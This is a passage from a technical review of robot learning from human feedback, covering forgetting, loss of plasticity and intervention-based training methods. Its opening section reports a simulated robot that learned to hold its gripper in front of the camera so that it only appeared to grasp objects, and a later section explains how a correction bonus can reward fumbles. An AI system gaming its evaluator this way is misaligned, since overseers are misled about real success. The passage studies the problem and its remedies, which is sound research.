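The program must also allow for the trainer's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* found that just over a second worked for its trainer and task. If the delay is set wrong, the robot learns to repeat whatever it did just before or after the action that the person liked.

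### Learning to look successful

TAMER and COACH both rely on the trainer seeing what happened. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and a network learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to maximise the predicted approval. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

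A robot can learn to fool a judge without having a concept of deception. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at random. In 20 it grasps the object, and in 80 its gripper hovers in front of the camera at an angle that looks like a grasp. A judge who can't tell the difference approves all 100. A policy trained to copy the approved attempts in proportion will win approval every time, but it will actually grasp the object only 20% of the time. More practice won't help, because real and apparent grasps earn the same reward. If hovering is also quicker or easier than grasping, a robot that maximises reward over time will learn to hover instead.

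Neither a lower discount factor nor reading praise as a message prevents this habit, because the judgement itself is wrong. The judge needs information that separates the two cases, such as the thick lines provided. A second camera or a force sensor in the gripper could also provide it. The operators of the 96-robot fleet described earlier had this information because they reset the scene after each attempt and could see where the objects had ended up.

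A learned judge adds a further risk because it can be wrong even about things a person would see at once. It is trained on behaviour the robot has already shown, but reinforcement learning pushes the robot towards whatever the judge scores highly, including behaviour no one has checked. People can reduce this risk by judging the robot's newest attempts and retraining the judge on them. They also need to measure success separately, for example by lifting the gripper and checking whether the object comes with it, because the judge's scores can rise without the robot getting better at the task.

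## Early habits that persist and skills that fade with further training

The order of a robot's lessons affects what it learns, as Pathak and Krishna found when they shuffled the training sessions. Early experience can leave a robot unable to learn from what comes later. Later training can also erase skills the robot already had.

### The primacy bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. All their evidence comes from simulation.

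Many reinforcement learning programs store their experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random draws from it. Older experience comes up more often because it has been available for longer. If a program trains once per step on $b$ draws from everything stored so far, then by step $N$ it has used the experience from step $i$ about

$$\sum_{t=i}^{N}\frac{b}{t}\approx b\,\ln\frac{N}{i}$$

times. After a million steps, it has used step 100 about $9.2b$ times and step 500,000 only $0.7b$ times.

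Nikishin and colleagues exaggerated this imbalance on purpose. They let a simulated four-legged robot take 100 steps, trained its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then returned to normal training. Almost a million steps later, the robot still hadn't recovered.

The later experience was good enough to learn from. In another test, the researchers trained the robot nine times per step instead of once, and it again learned poorly. They then gave its recorded experience to a copy with fresh random weights, and the copy quickly learned to run well.

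To correct this, they periodically reset the last layers of the network (or, in one program, the whole network) to new random weights and kept the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, the average score (leaving out the best and worst quarters of runs) rose from 501 to 656 for a program that received exact measurements and from 569 to 762 for one that received images. Resets helped most when the program trained many times per step, and hardly at all on tasks it already learned well. Emptying the buffer as well made the results much worse.

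Performance drops after every reset and takes a few thousand steps or more to recover. During that time, a physical robot could move clumsily or dangerously. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the reset network on stored data for a while before it acts again.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become a poor learner without such heavy early training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every attempt.

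This decline in the ability to learn is called *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks but may still learn new ones well. In the ant's network, most units had become inactive. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt.

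Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the ant's trouble to something simpler. To explore, PPO adds random noise to each action, and the noise usually shrinks as training goes on. If the policy aims for $\mu$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the robot's action is $a$, training changes the aim in proportion to

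$$\nabla_\mu \log \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Since $a-\mu$ is typically about as large as $\sigma$, this is about $1/\sigma$. When the noise falls to a tenth of its original level, the gradient from each lesson becomes about ten times larger. The curvature of the loss grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so the largest stable training step becomes about 100 times smaller.

Grieco and colleagues repeated the ant experiment and recorded the noise. Plain PPO did as well as the runs that penalised large weights when it used the noise levels copied from those runs. When the ants walked without noise, continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than both of these methods. Taking smaller training steps as the noise shrank prevented the collapse, but the ant's reward stayed at just over 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Oversized steps therefore explain the collapse but not all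 of the failure to adapt.

The researchers also tested the idea on a real arm, although all the training took place in simulation. They taught the simulated arm to reach for targets, then locked its first joint and trained it further. Resetting the noise to its original level let the arm solve the changed task within 100 rounds of training. On the real arm, over 50 targets, the policy trained this way scored 0.045 on average, and those trained without the reset scored about −0.01. They tested only one policy per method on the real arm.

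Grieco and colleagues conclude that noise levels can fully explain why the remedies work. This can't be true of every network that loses plasticity, because Dohare and colleagues found the same decline in image classifiers, which don't explore. Those networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, such as telling cats from houses, but after 2,000 tasks they did little or no better than a simple linear model.

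Other work also points to several causes. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks lost much less plasticity when image and text tasks changed gradually than when they changed abruptly. According to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), randomness in the environment speeds up the loss, but in the hardest settings the main failure is unstable estimates of future reward. Some engineers take precautions even though there is no agreed explanation. *Ratatouille* (2025), a method for teaching robots to move among people, shifts the policy's weights 30% of the way towards a random network every 50,000 training steps, with smaller shifts late in training.

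### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

Forgetting was already a concern with ALVINN, the van that learned to steer from a human driver. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau warned that a long straight stretch near the end of training would make the network "forget" curves and always steer straight ahead. On a straight road, any change to the weights that encourages steering straight ahead lowers the loss, even if it makes steering on curves worse.

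Pomerleau's software therefore kept a buffer of 200 images and trained on all of them in each cycle, which took about six seconds. Each new camera image and its 14 shifted copies replaced 15 images in the buffer. If the software had always dropped the oldest images, 80 seconds of straight road would have removed every image of a curve.

In the version that Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the system dropped from its buffer the ten images that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. The random choices were there to remove the driver's occasional steering mistakes. The network couldn't learn to fit these mistakes, so dropping only the images it handled best would have kept them until they filled the buffer.

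Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use a standard approximation for the damage that new training does. If it changes the weights $\theta$ by $\Delta$, the loss on old tasks becomes

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,$$

where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the old skills are to each change. Suppose there are only two weights, with sensitivities of 1 and 0.01. Changing the first by 1 adds 0.5 to the old loss, and changing the second by 1 adds only 0.005. Training on new data alone takes no account of this difference.

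A large network can change in more directions without affecting old skills, though size alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Hu and colleagues measured how sensitive old skills were to changes in the directions in which new lessons pushed a network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sensitivity was 0.02 for a VLA with 7 billion weights and 0.16 for a network with 12 million.

### Forgetting in large robot models

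Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robots in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They taught π0.5 five one-arm tasks, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, and five two-arm tasks in a separate series. The table gives the average score over the five tasks at the end of training. A perfect performance scores 100, and completed steps earn partial credit.

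| Training | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the robot averaged 99 points on the first four one-arm tasks immediately after learning each one, but only 18 at the end. It still learned new tasks well, scoring on average 11.6 points higher on each than a model trained on that task alone. The robot therefore forgot old tasks without losing plasticity, although it learned only five tasks, compared with 2,000 in Dohare and colleagues' image tests.

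*Replay* means mixing some old demonstrations into the new training. For the one-arm tasks, Zhu and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations per task, kept 100 old ones in total, and used them in a fifth of the training batches. Keeping only about ten worked nearly as well, and even a single demonstration per old task cut the average loss from 81 points to 9. The results also depended on how often the robot practised the old demonstrations. Using them in 5% of batches left a loss of 21 points, while using them in half protected old skills but made new ones harder to learn.

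When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, the same replay settings no longer protected the two-arm skills. They explain that training on one-arm tasks suppresses the idle arm's movements. Replaying old demonstrations more often, with two-arm examples twice as common as one-arm ones, reduced the average loss across all ten tasks to 2.7 points.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports tests in simulation, where this resistance depended on replaying old training data. On one set of LIBERO tasks without replay, π0's success rate fell 70 points and GR00T N1.5's fell 75, much like the real robots' success rates. When a fifth of the old data was replayed, neither model lost more than half a point. Pretraining made the biggest difference when little old data was replayed. With 2% of it, the large pretrained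 models lost about 10 to 20 points, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests understate forgetting because the tasks resemble each other and may have been part of the model's original training. Some of these tests also scale the robot's actions using data from tasks it hasn't reached yet, which a robot in real use wouldn't have.

A skill that seems lost may be easy to restore. In the simulation study, π0 regained its best performance on a forgotten task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps when retrained on all of that task's original data. A small model needed 33% to 187%. The study tested only useful skills, but a bad habit that seems gone might return just as quickly.

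### How reinforcement learning treats earlier lessons

Hu and colleagues found that a VLA forgot much less when it learned each new task by reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. In a set of simulated tasks, it lost 0.3 points on earlier tasks without any replay, compared with 78.7 points with supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.001. If that action appears in the new demonstrations, supervised training raises its probability until the policy matches the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries the action only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the policy moves away from its old behaviour gradually.

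Forgetting also depended on how the weights were updated. Hu and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation*, which freezes the original weights and learns a restricted set of changes to add to them. When they let every weight change freely, the loss on earlier tasks rose to 40.9 points. Forgetting also returned when they replaced the VLA with the 12-million-weight network, which ended with an average success rate of only 13%.

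Reinforcement learning can erase what demonstrations taught. Du's thesis on simulated robot hands, *Teaching Bimanual dexterous manipulations with Interactive Demonstrations and Reinforcement Learning*, describes how the effect of demonstrations gradually vanishes when they serve only as a starting point. Once reinforcement learning begins, the robot keeps the demonstrated movements only if they earn reward.

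Suppose a robot has learned a careful release that takes 30 steps longer than a careless one, and it receives a reward of 1 when the cup is in place. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay multiplies the reward's value by $0.99^{30}\approx0.74$. Training will favour the careless release if it succeeds more than 74% as often as the careful one.

This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' results, because they measured whether the robot could still complete earlier tasks, not whether it moved as its teachers had. Du's remedy is to add demonstrations as the robot progresses, for example by showing it how to stack objects only once it can grasp them.

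### Retraining on the robot's own attempts

A robot can also learn from recordings of its own behaviour. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes systems that alternate between collecting real-world data and retraining. The effect of retraining depends on which of the robot's attempts it uses.

Suppose a robot has two ways of releasing a cup and uses the careful one in a share $p$ of its attempts. If engineers train a new policy to copy all these attempts, it will on average use the careful release just as often, so the training brings no improvement. The robot may also lose variety by chance. We can measure variety by $p(1-p)$, whose expected value shrinks by a factor of $1-1/n$ per round if each round of training uses only the latest $n$ attempts. With 20 attempts per round, an average of 36% of the variety remains after 20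 rounds, even if both releases work equally well. Keeping the original demonstrations in the training data counteracts this loss.

Cloning only the successful attempts changes the odds of a careful release to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the success rates of the careful and the careless release. If the careless release always tips the cup, a single round removes it. If both releases get the cup into place equally often, the filter has no effect on the habit, however clumsy it looks.

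Filtering can even entrench a habit. Suppose the careful release works 60% of the time so far but would be better with practice, while the careless one works 90% of the time. If the robot starts by using both equally, the careful release falls to about 12% of attempts after five rounds of filtering.

Keeping only successful attempts also skews the recordings towards easy situations. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts from an easy starting position and 20 of 100 from a hard one, 83% of the recordings kept will show the easy position. The phone-packing fleet countered this by using its failures to choose which successes to practise more.

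That fleet's improvement is the evidence that this kind of training can work on real robots. In simulation, Hu and colleagues' VLA learned from its own attempts, with a reward only for success, and its success rate on one set of tasks rose from 57% to 81%. Its success rate on related tasks it hadn't practised also rose, from 51.5% to 57.1%, so the training didn't narrow its abilities in that respect. In both cases, the training needed a reliable way to recognise success.

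Neither method can reinforce a movement that the robot never tries. If a successful attempt includes a fumble, cloning it teaches the robot both the fumble and the recovery, as cloning a clumsy human demonstration does.

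## Learning when a person takes over, and the new habits this can teach

A supervisor who takes over partway through an attempt can show the robot a movement it would never have tried, in the situation where it needs that movement. The recording then contains both the robot's actions and the person's, and what the robot learns depends on how engineers use each part.

### One intervention from start to finish

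Imagine a robot arm carrying the yellow cup towards the red one while a supervisor watches. The approach goes well, but the yellow cup catches on the rim of the red one and the arm keeps pushing. Two seconds later, the supervisor takes the controls, lifts the cup clear, lines it up, lowers it into place and hands control back. The robot opens its gripper and withdraws.

When a supervisor lets the robot continue, they show mild approval, because they saw no reason to step in even if they might have chosen another path. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that most methods ignore this information. Their method models when a person would step in, so it can also learn from periods without intervention. They report that a handful of interventions is enough to train a policy.

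The pushing was a mistake, but the recording shows only when the supervisor took over, not when things began to go wrong. Lifting the cup clear is a recovery, useful only after a failed insertion. Lining the cup up and lowering it are ordinary steps of the task, though they start from an unusual position. Handing back control suggests the supervisor expects the robot to manage from there.

The lift is the risky part to copy. If the policy's inputs don't show that an insertion has failed, it may learn to lift the cup when nothing is wrong.

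### Copying only the person's actions

DAgger needs people to label situations while the robot stays in control, and people do this badly. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person take over instead ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). A driver watches the car, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, steers the car back and returns control. Only the actions recorded while the driver was in control are added to the original demonstrations as training data.

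The car in their tests had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded moments of human driving, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger was faster and steadier than DAgger or plain cloning at learning to avoid collisions and stay on the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver felt the policy's greater control as a lag in the steering and so gave worse labels.

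HG-DAgger also produces a warning signal. It trains several networks on the same data and records how much they disagree each time the driver takes over. The average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers becomes a threshold, and disagreement above it suggests that the finished policy will do badly in that situation. The method still depends on a supervisor who can spot danger in time, so Kelly and colleagues advise against it where nobody could react fast enough.

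Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, found another drawback when they taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn. With HG-DAgger, the car learned to avoid collisions but weaved jerkily. The table shows how many recorded moments HG-DAgger, plain cloning and the team's own method (EIL) each needed before the car stopped colliding, and how jerky the steering was at the end of training.

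| Method | Moments of human control | All recorded moments | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Cloning gave the smoothest steering, but the car never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger needed the least data, and most of that data showed the driver swerving abruptly out of trouble. Although each swerve was right at the time, the car picked up a bad habit of swerving from them.

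Spencer and colleagues also show that HG-DAgger does not directly train a robot to avoid needing help. The corrections cover only what happens after a person takes over, so a car could copy every correction perfectly and still head for the wall as often as before.

Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, found that HG-DAgger drove more like a person than the other methods. The starting data may explain the difference. Their policies began with 10,000 moments of normal driving, while the small car began with a single example run, so rescues made up a much larger share of its training data.

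### Learning from the robot's actions too

EIL, short for Expert Intervention Learning, uses the whole recording. It gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a cost $Q(s,a)$, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. Training adds up three kinds of penalty:

- If the robot acted and nobody stepped in, the action was good enough, so its cost should not exceed a threshold $B$. The penalty is $\max(0,\,Q(s,a)-B)$.
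- The robot's last 15 actions before a takeover were bad, so their cost should be above $B$. The penalty is $\max(0,\,B-Q(s,a))$.
- The person's action should cost less than every alternative $a'$. The penalty is $\sum_{a'}\max(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,a'))$.

The small car steered more smoothly with EIL because it treated the stretches when the person didn't take over as examples of acceptable driving and the swerves towards the wall as examples of bad driving.

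In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the supervisor stepped in. An overeager supervisor did extra work and kept the car out of situations it could have learned from, while a very patient one taught it little. In a racing game, the supervisor was a program that often judged similar-looking situations differently. Because of this inconsistency, both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving after learning quickly at first.

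Sirius, a system for robot arms that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe, keeps ordinary cloning but changes how much each moment counts. It also singles out the robot's last 15 actions before a takeover. On their robot these took about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. If a class of moments $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and should make up a share $P^*(c)$ of the training, each moment in it gets the weight

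$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

Corrections get half of the total training weight, demonstrations keep their share of the dataset, and the robot's actions just before a takeover get no weight. The robot's other actions get the rest. In a dataset with 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 8% actions just before takeovers and 62% other robot actions, each correction would count five times as much as it would without weighting, and each of the other robot actions about half as much.

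A weight of zero stops the robot from learning to push a jammed cup harder, but it doesn't teach the robot that pushing is wrong. EIL teaches this by raising the penalty for pushing.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than with earlier methods. Performance dropped when they removed any of the special weights, or when corrections made up much more or less than half of the training. When storage was limited, keeping the attempts with the most interventions worked best. On one task, the robot learned at least as well from 500 such attempts, about 15% of the total, as from the full set. A single operator supervised each task, so another person's timing might give different results.

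*ARMADA* (2025) compared Sirius with its own system, which detects failures by itself and rewinds the robot before a person helps. Over two rounds of retraining, the share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA started with more human control because of the rewinding, so it had more to cut.

### When people step in and how well they correct

EIL and Sirius both assume that a takeover comes soon after the robot's mistake and that the person's actions are worth copying. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions. Eight people with experience steering robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a separate policy to do each task well and used it to estimate the value $V^*(s)$ of each situation, which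 rises as the robot gets closer to success.

The robot's individual actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times. But people tended to step in when progress had stalled, which the researchers express as

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta ,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps to look back and $\delta$ is the least progress that people accept. In recordings set aside for testing, this rule caught 61% of the steps where people intervened, and 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on single bad actions caught 45%, with 11% of its flags correct. Stalled progress is the better predictor, but a supervisor who follows it exactly would still step in far more often than people do.

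This makes it hard to tell which actions caused the problem. If a cup slipped in the gripper five seconds before the takeover, the last 15 actions may be harmless attempts to continue the task. Sirius would then ignore those attempts and copy the slip, and EIL would treat the slip as good enough.

The corrections were also flawed. By the researchers' estimate, a person's corrective action left the robot 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from success than when they began. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

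Some corrections used a different method from the one the robot eventually settled on, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either side can work, but a policy that copies both may switch between them. These estimates also depend on the reference policy, which may undervalue methods it rarely used in training.

### Letting results decide

Reinforcement learning can use corrections without assuming that they are right, because the reward shows whether they helped. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes HIL-SERL, which stores every moment of an attempt, whoever is in control. It also copies the corrections into a second store, which starts with demonstrations and supplies half of each training batch. The robot therefore trains often on corrections even though they are rare, but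 judges them by the same reward as its own actions. Luo and colleagues report nearly perfect success on a range of real tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

Later comparisons were less favourable to HIL-SERL. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise simulated robots, and HIL-SERL failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried it on two tasks with a limit of a few dozen attempts. It never succeeded, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. They point out that HIL-SERL learns its policy from scratch, which takes more than a few dozen attempts for tasks that last up to a minute.

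RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, starts from a pretrained VLA. It combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by teleoperation (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *HIL-UMI*). A second network estimates the advantage of each action, and during training a "good" or "bad" label is added to the robot's instruction. When the robot is in use, the label is always "good". This lets the robot learn from a recording of a careless release without learning to copy it. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that RECAP more than doubled the robot's output on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. However, RECAP labels every human correction "good", which is doubtful if 30% of interventions set the task back.

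BEE uses corrections to limit what reinforcement learning may change. It freezes a fine-tuned π0.5 and trains a small policy to adjust the actions that π0.5 proposes. Another network learns from past interventions how a person would correct each proposal. For each of the $D$ numbers that make up an action chunk, such as the angle of one joint at one moment, this network predicts the corrected value $\hat a_i$ and how much people's corrections vary, $\sigma_i$. The small policy then maximises reward while keeping its own action $a$ within the limit

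$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\le\varepsilon .$$

A deviation of 0.1 adds 1 to the sum where corrections typically vary by 0.1, but only about 0.11 where they vary by 0.3. The robot therefore stays closer to the person's choice where corrections vary less. When Zhao and colleagues measured corrections for plugging in a phone charger, the most variable joint varied about three times as much as the most consistent one.

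BEE raised the average success rate over three real tasks and one simulated one from 38.8% to 91.2%. For two of the real tasks, the researchers counted success only in the final, delicate phase. On the charger task, simply copying the operator's corrections with DAgger reduced success from 90% to 63%, while BEE reached 100%.

An operator can be consistently wrong, though. If an operator always tilts the charger the wrong way, the variation is small, so BEE holds the robot most tightly to that tilt. Zhao and colleagues leave tests with several operators to future work.

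The six methods use the parts of an intervention as follows.

| Method | Robot's actions that nobody interrupted | Robot's actions just before a takeover | Person's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignores them | Ignores them | Copies them |
| EIL | Counts them as good enough | Counts them as bad | Prefers them to all alternatives |
| Sirius | Copies them with less weight | Ignores them | Copies them with more weight |
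| HIL-SERL | Judges them by reward | Judges them by reward | Judges them by reward, with extra practice |
| RECAP | Labels them by estimated advantage | Labels them by estimated advantage | Labels them good |
| BEE | Judges them by reward | Judges them by reward | Judges them by reward and uses them to set limits |

### How a bonus for corrections can reward mistakes

Teegavarapu and colleagues wanted robots to try what people had shown them without having to copy it exactly. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus reward for each corrective action. A naive version of this bonus can teach a robot to get into trouble.

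Take a robot that is five steps from finishing a task worth a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Finishing directly is worth $0.9^4\approx0.66$. If the robot fumbles, it loses a step, and a supervisor then takes over and finishes the task in five steps. Without a bonus, the fumble is worth $0.9^5\approx0.59$, so the robot has a reason to avoid it. With a bonus of 0.2 for each corrective step, the fumble is worth

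$$0.59+0.2\,(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+0.9^4+0.9^5)\approx1.33 ,$$

which is twice as much as finishing directly.

The bonus spreads because reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the situation it leads to. The corrections raise the value of the situation in which the supervisor took over. This raises the value of the fumble that led there, and further updates raise the value of whatever came before it. As with the robot that went back and forth to collect praise, the feedback was sensible, and the problem comes from adding it up over time.

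Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$
$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $b$ is the bonus (zero unless the person was in control), and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The policy maximises the optimistic estimate, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but that estimate takes future value from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which never includes a bonus. In the example, the fumble is worth 0.59 again, less than the 0.66 for finishing directly. At the moment of takeover, the first corrective action is worth $0.66+0.2=0.86$, so the robot still has an incentive to try it there.

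Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. With a single estimate, the bonus spread to every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck. With two estimates, it reached the goal. In simulated arm tasks, the single estimate did worse as the bonus grew, while the version with two worked across a fiftyfold range of bonuses. The separation isn't complete, because a neural network also raises its estimates for situations that look similar to those with a bonus. If the moments before a takeover resemble those after it, some of the bonus may still spread between them.

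The researchers compared Q-OIL with the same method without the bonus on real two-armed robots. With Q-OIL, the robots put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10. Without the bonus, they never succeeded with the bottle and poured the beans in 3 of 10 attempts. People also had to control the robots less during training with Q-OIL, for 18% of steps instead of 25% on the bottle task and 11% instead of 24% on the beans task.

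### Recoveries when nothing is wrong

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) noticed that robots trained on people's corrections often made recovery movements during attempts that were going well. They suspected that supervisors were stepping in too late. A correction that begins after an error has to undo the error first, so the recording starts with a recovery.

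The PHIL system lets supervisors see what the robot is about to do. A headset displays the next 1.5 seconds of planned movement as coloured trails in the real workspace and updates them every half second. If the plan looks wrong, the supervisor takes over before the robot carries it out. The policy keeps planning during the takeover, and the supervisor hands back control once the displayed plan looks right.

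To measure the habit, Jiang and colleagues taught a robot arm four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They trained policies by HG-DAgger with either late or early corrections, starting from three different numbers of demonstrations per task. They counted needless recoveries in ten successful attempts for each combination of task, correction timing and number of demonstrations. Policies trained on late corrections made 214 needless recoveries in 120 attempts, compared with 21 for those trained on early corrections.

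Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both groups, so the amount of correction data doesn't explain this tenfold difference. But within the late group, the habit grew with that share. In towel folding, the policies made 15 needless recoveries when corrections were 16% of the data, 19 when they were 23%, and 24 when they were 40%. Sirius raises corrections to half of the training, so it may encourage the same habit. Liu and colleagues measured success and human workload, which might not reveal it.

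A likely reason for the habit is that the robot doesn't remember what it just did, like the one that kept lining up the table leg. A gripper hovering above a carrot looks much the same before a first grasp as after a failed one.

### What earlier correction did for success

PHIL also changes how the robot learns from a correction. It pairs the movement that the robot had planned, $A^-$, with the movement that took place instead, $A^+$. With $\ell(A)$ as the cloning loss on a movement, it adds the loss

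$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)]\big)$$

to ordinary cloning of the original demonstrations. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the policy comes to fit the correction better than its own rejected plan. Unlike a weight of zero in Sirius, this pushes the policy away from the rejected movement.

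With five attempts' worth of corrections in each case, a policy trained only on the task's demonstrations averaged 70.3% success with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. A pretrained VLA averaged 76.9% with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger. PHIL differed from HG-DAgger in two ways, using early corrections instead of late ones and the new loss instead of cloning. Jiang and colleagues tested these differences separately, using the policy without pretraining and the fewest demonstrations.

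| Training | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Cloning | Late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Cloning | Early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Cloning | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| PHIL's loss | Late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| PHIL's loss | Early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| PHIL's loss | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. Without PHIL's loss, earlier correction helped a cloned policy on the lemon task, made little difference on the banana and carrot tasks, and may have hurt on the towel task. Early corrections did better than late ones on all four tasks when PHIL's loss was used.

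The mixed data came from two attempts with early corrections and three with late ones. Cloning averaged 52% with this mixture, better than with either kind alone and almost as high as the 54% for PHIL's loss with early corrections. But PHIL's loss averaged only 12% with the mixture, less than the 16% for robots that had received no corrections.

Jiang and colleagues don't explain this collapse. The two kinds of correction may contradict each other. After a missed grasp, a late correction might teach the robot to prefer backing away over moving forward, while an early correction in a similar-looking scene might teach the reverse. Cloning can keep both movements as options, but a loss that penalizes the rejected movement could penalize both. Whatever the cause, a team that switches to PHIL's loss may not be able to reuse its old corrections safely.

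### Other ways to correct before the mistake

Stopping an action before it happens matters even more when the robot works with people, because a badly timed remark can't be undone. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human supervision*, used a method called SPARC ("Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies") to teach a robot tutor on the job. The robot accompanied children playing an educational game about food webs and could offer hints, encouragement or praise. At first, the supervisor chose the robot's actions. As the robot learned, it began to propose its own, and carried them out unless the supervisor cancelled them first.

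The study involved 75 children. After a period of teaching, the robot ran sessions without the supervisor's help, and its pattern of actions resembled the one it had been taught. SPARC keeps most mistakes away from the child and out of the recordings, but it counts a lack of response as approval, so a supervisor who is distracted for a few seconds approves whatever the robot proposes.

Han and colleagues avoid physical mistakes by leaving the robot out of the teaching session. A person performs the task with a handheld gripper that carries a camera, while the robot's policy uses the same images to predict what the robot would do. If the predictions differ strongly from the person's movement, the person records a new demonstration from that point to the end of the current step. On a table-clearing task, the method gave better results than HG-DAgger and collected data 5.6 times as fast. But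 the robot never acts, so the recordings can't include the situations its own errors would lead to.

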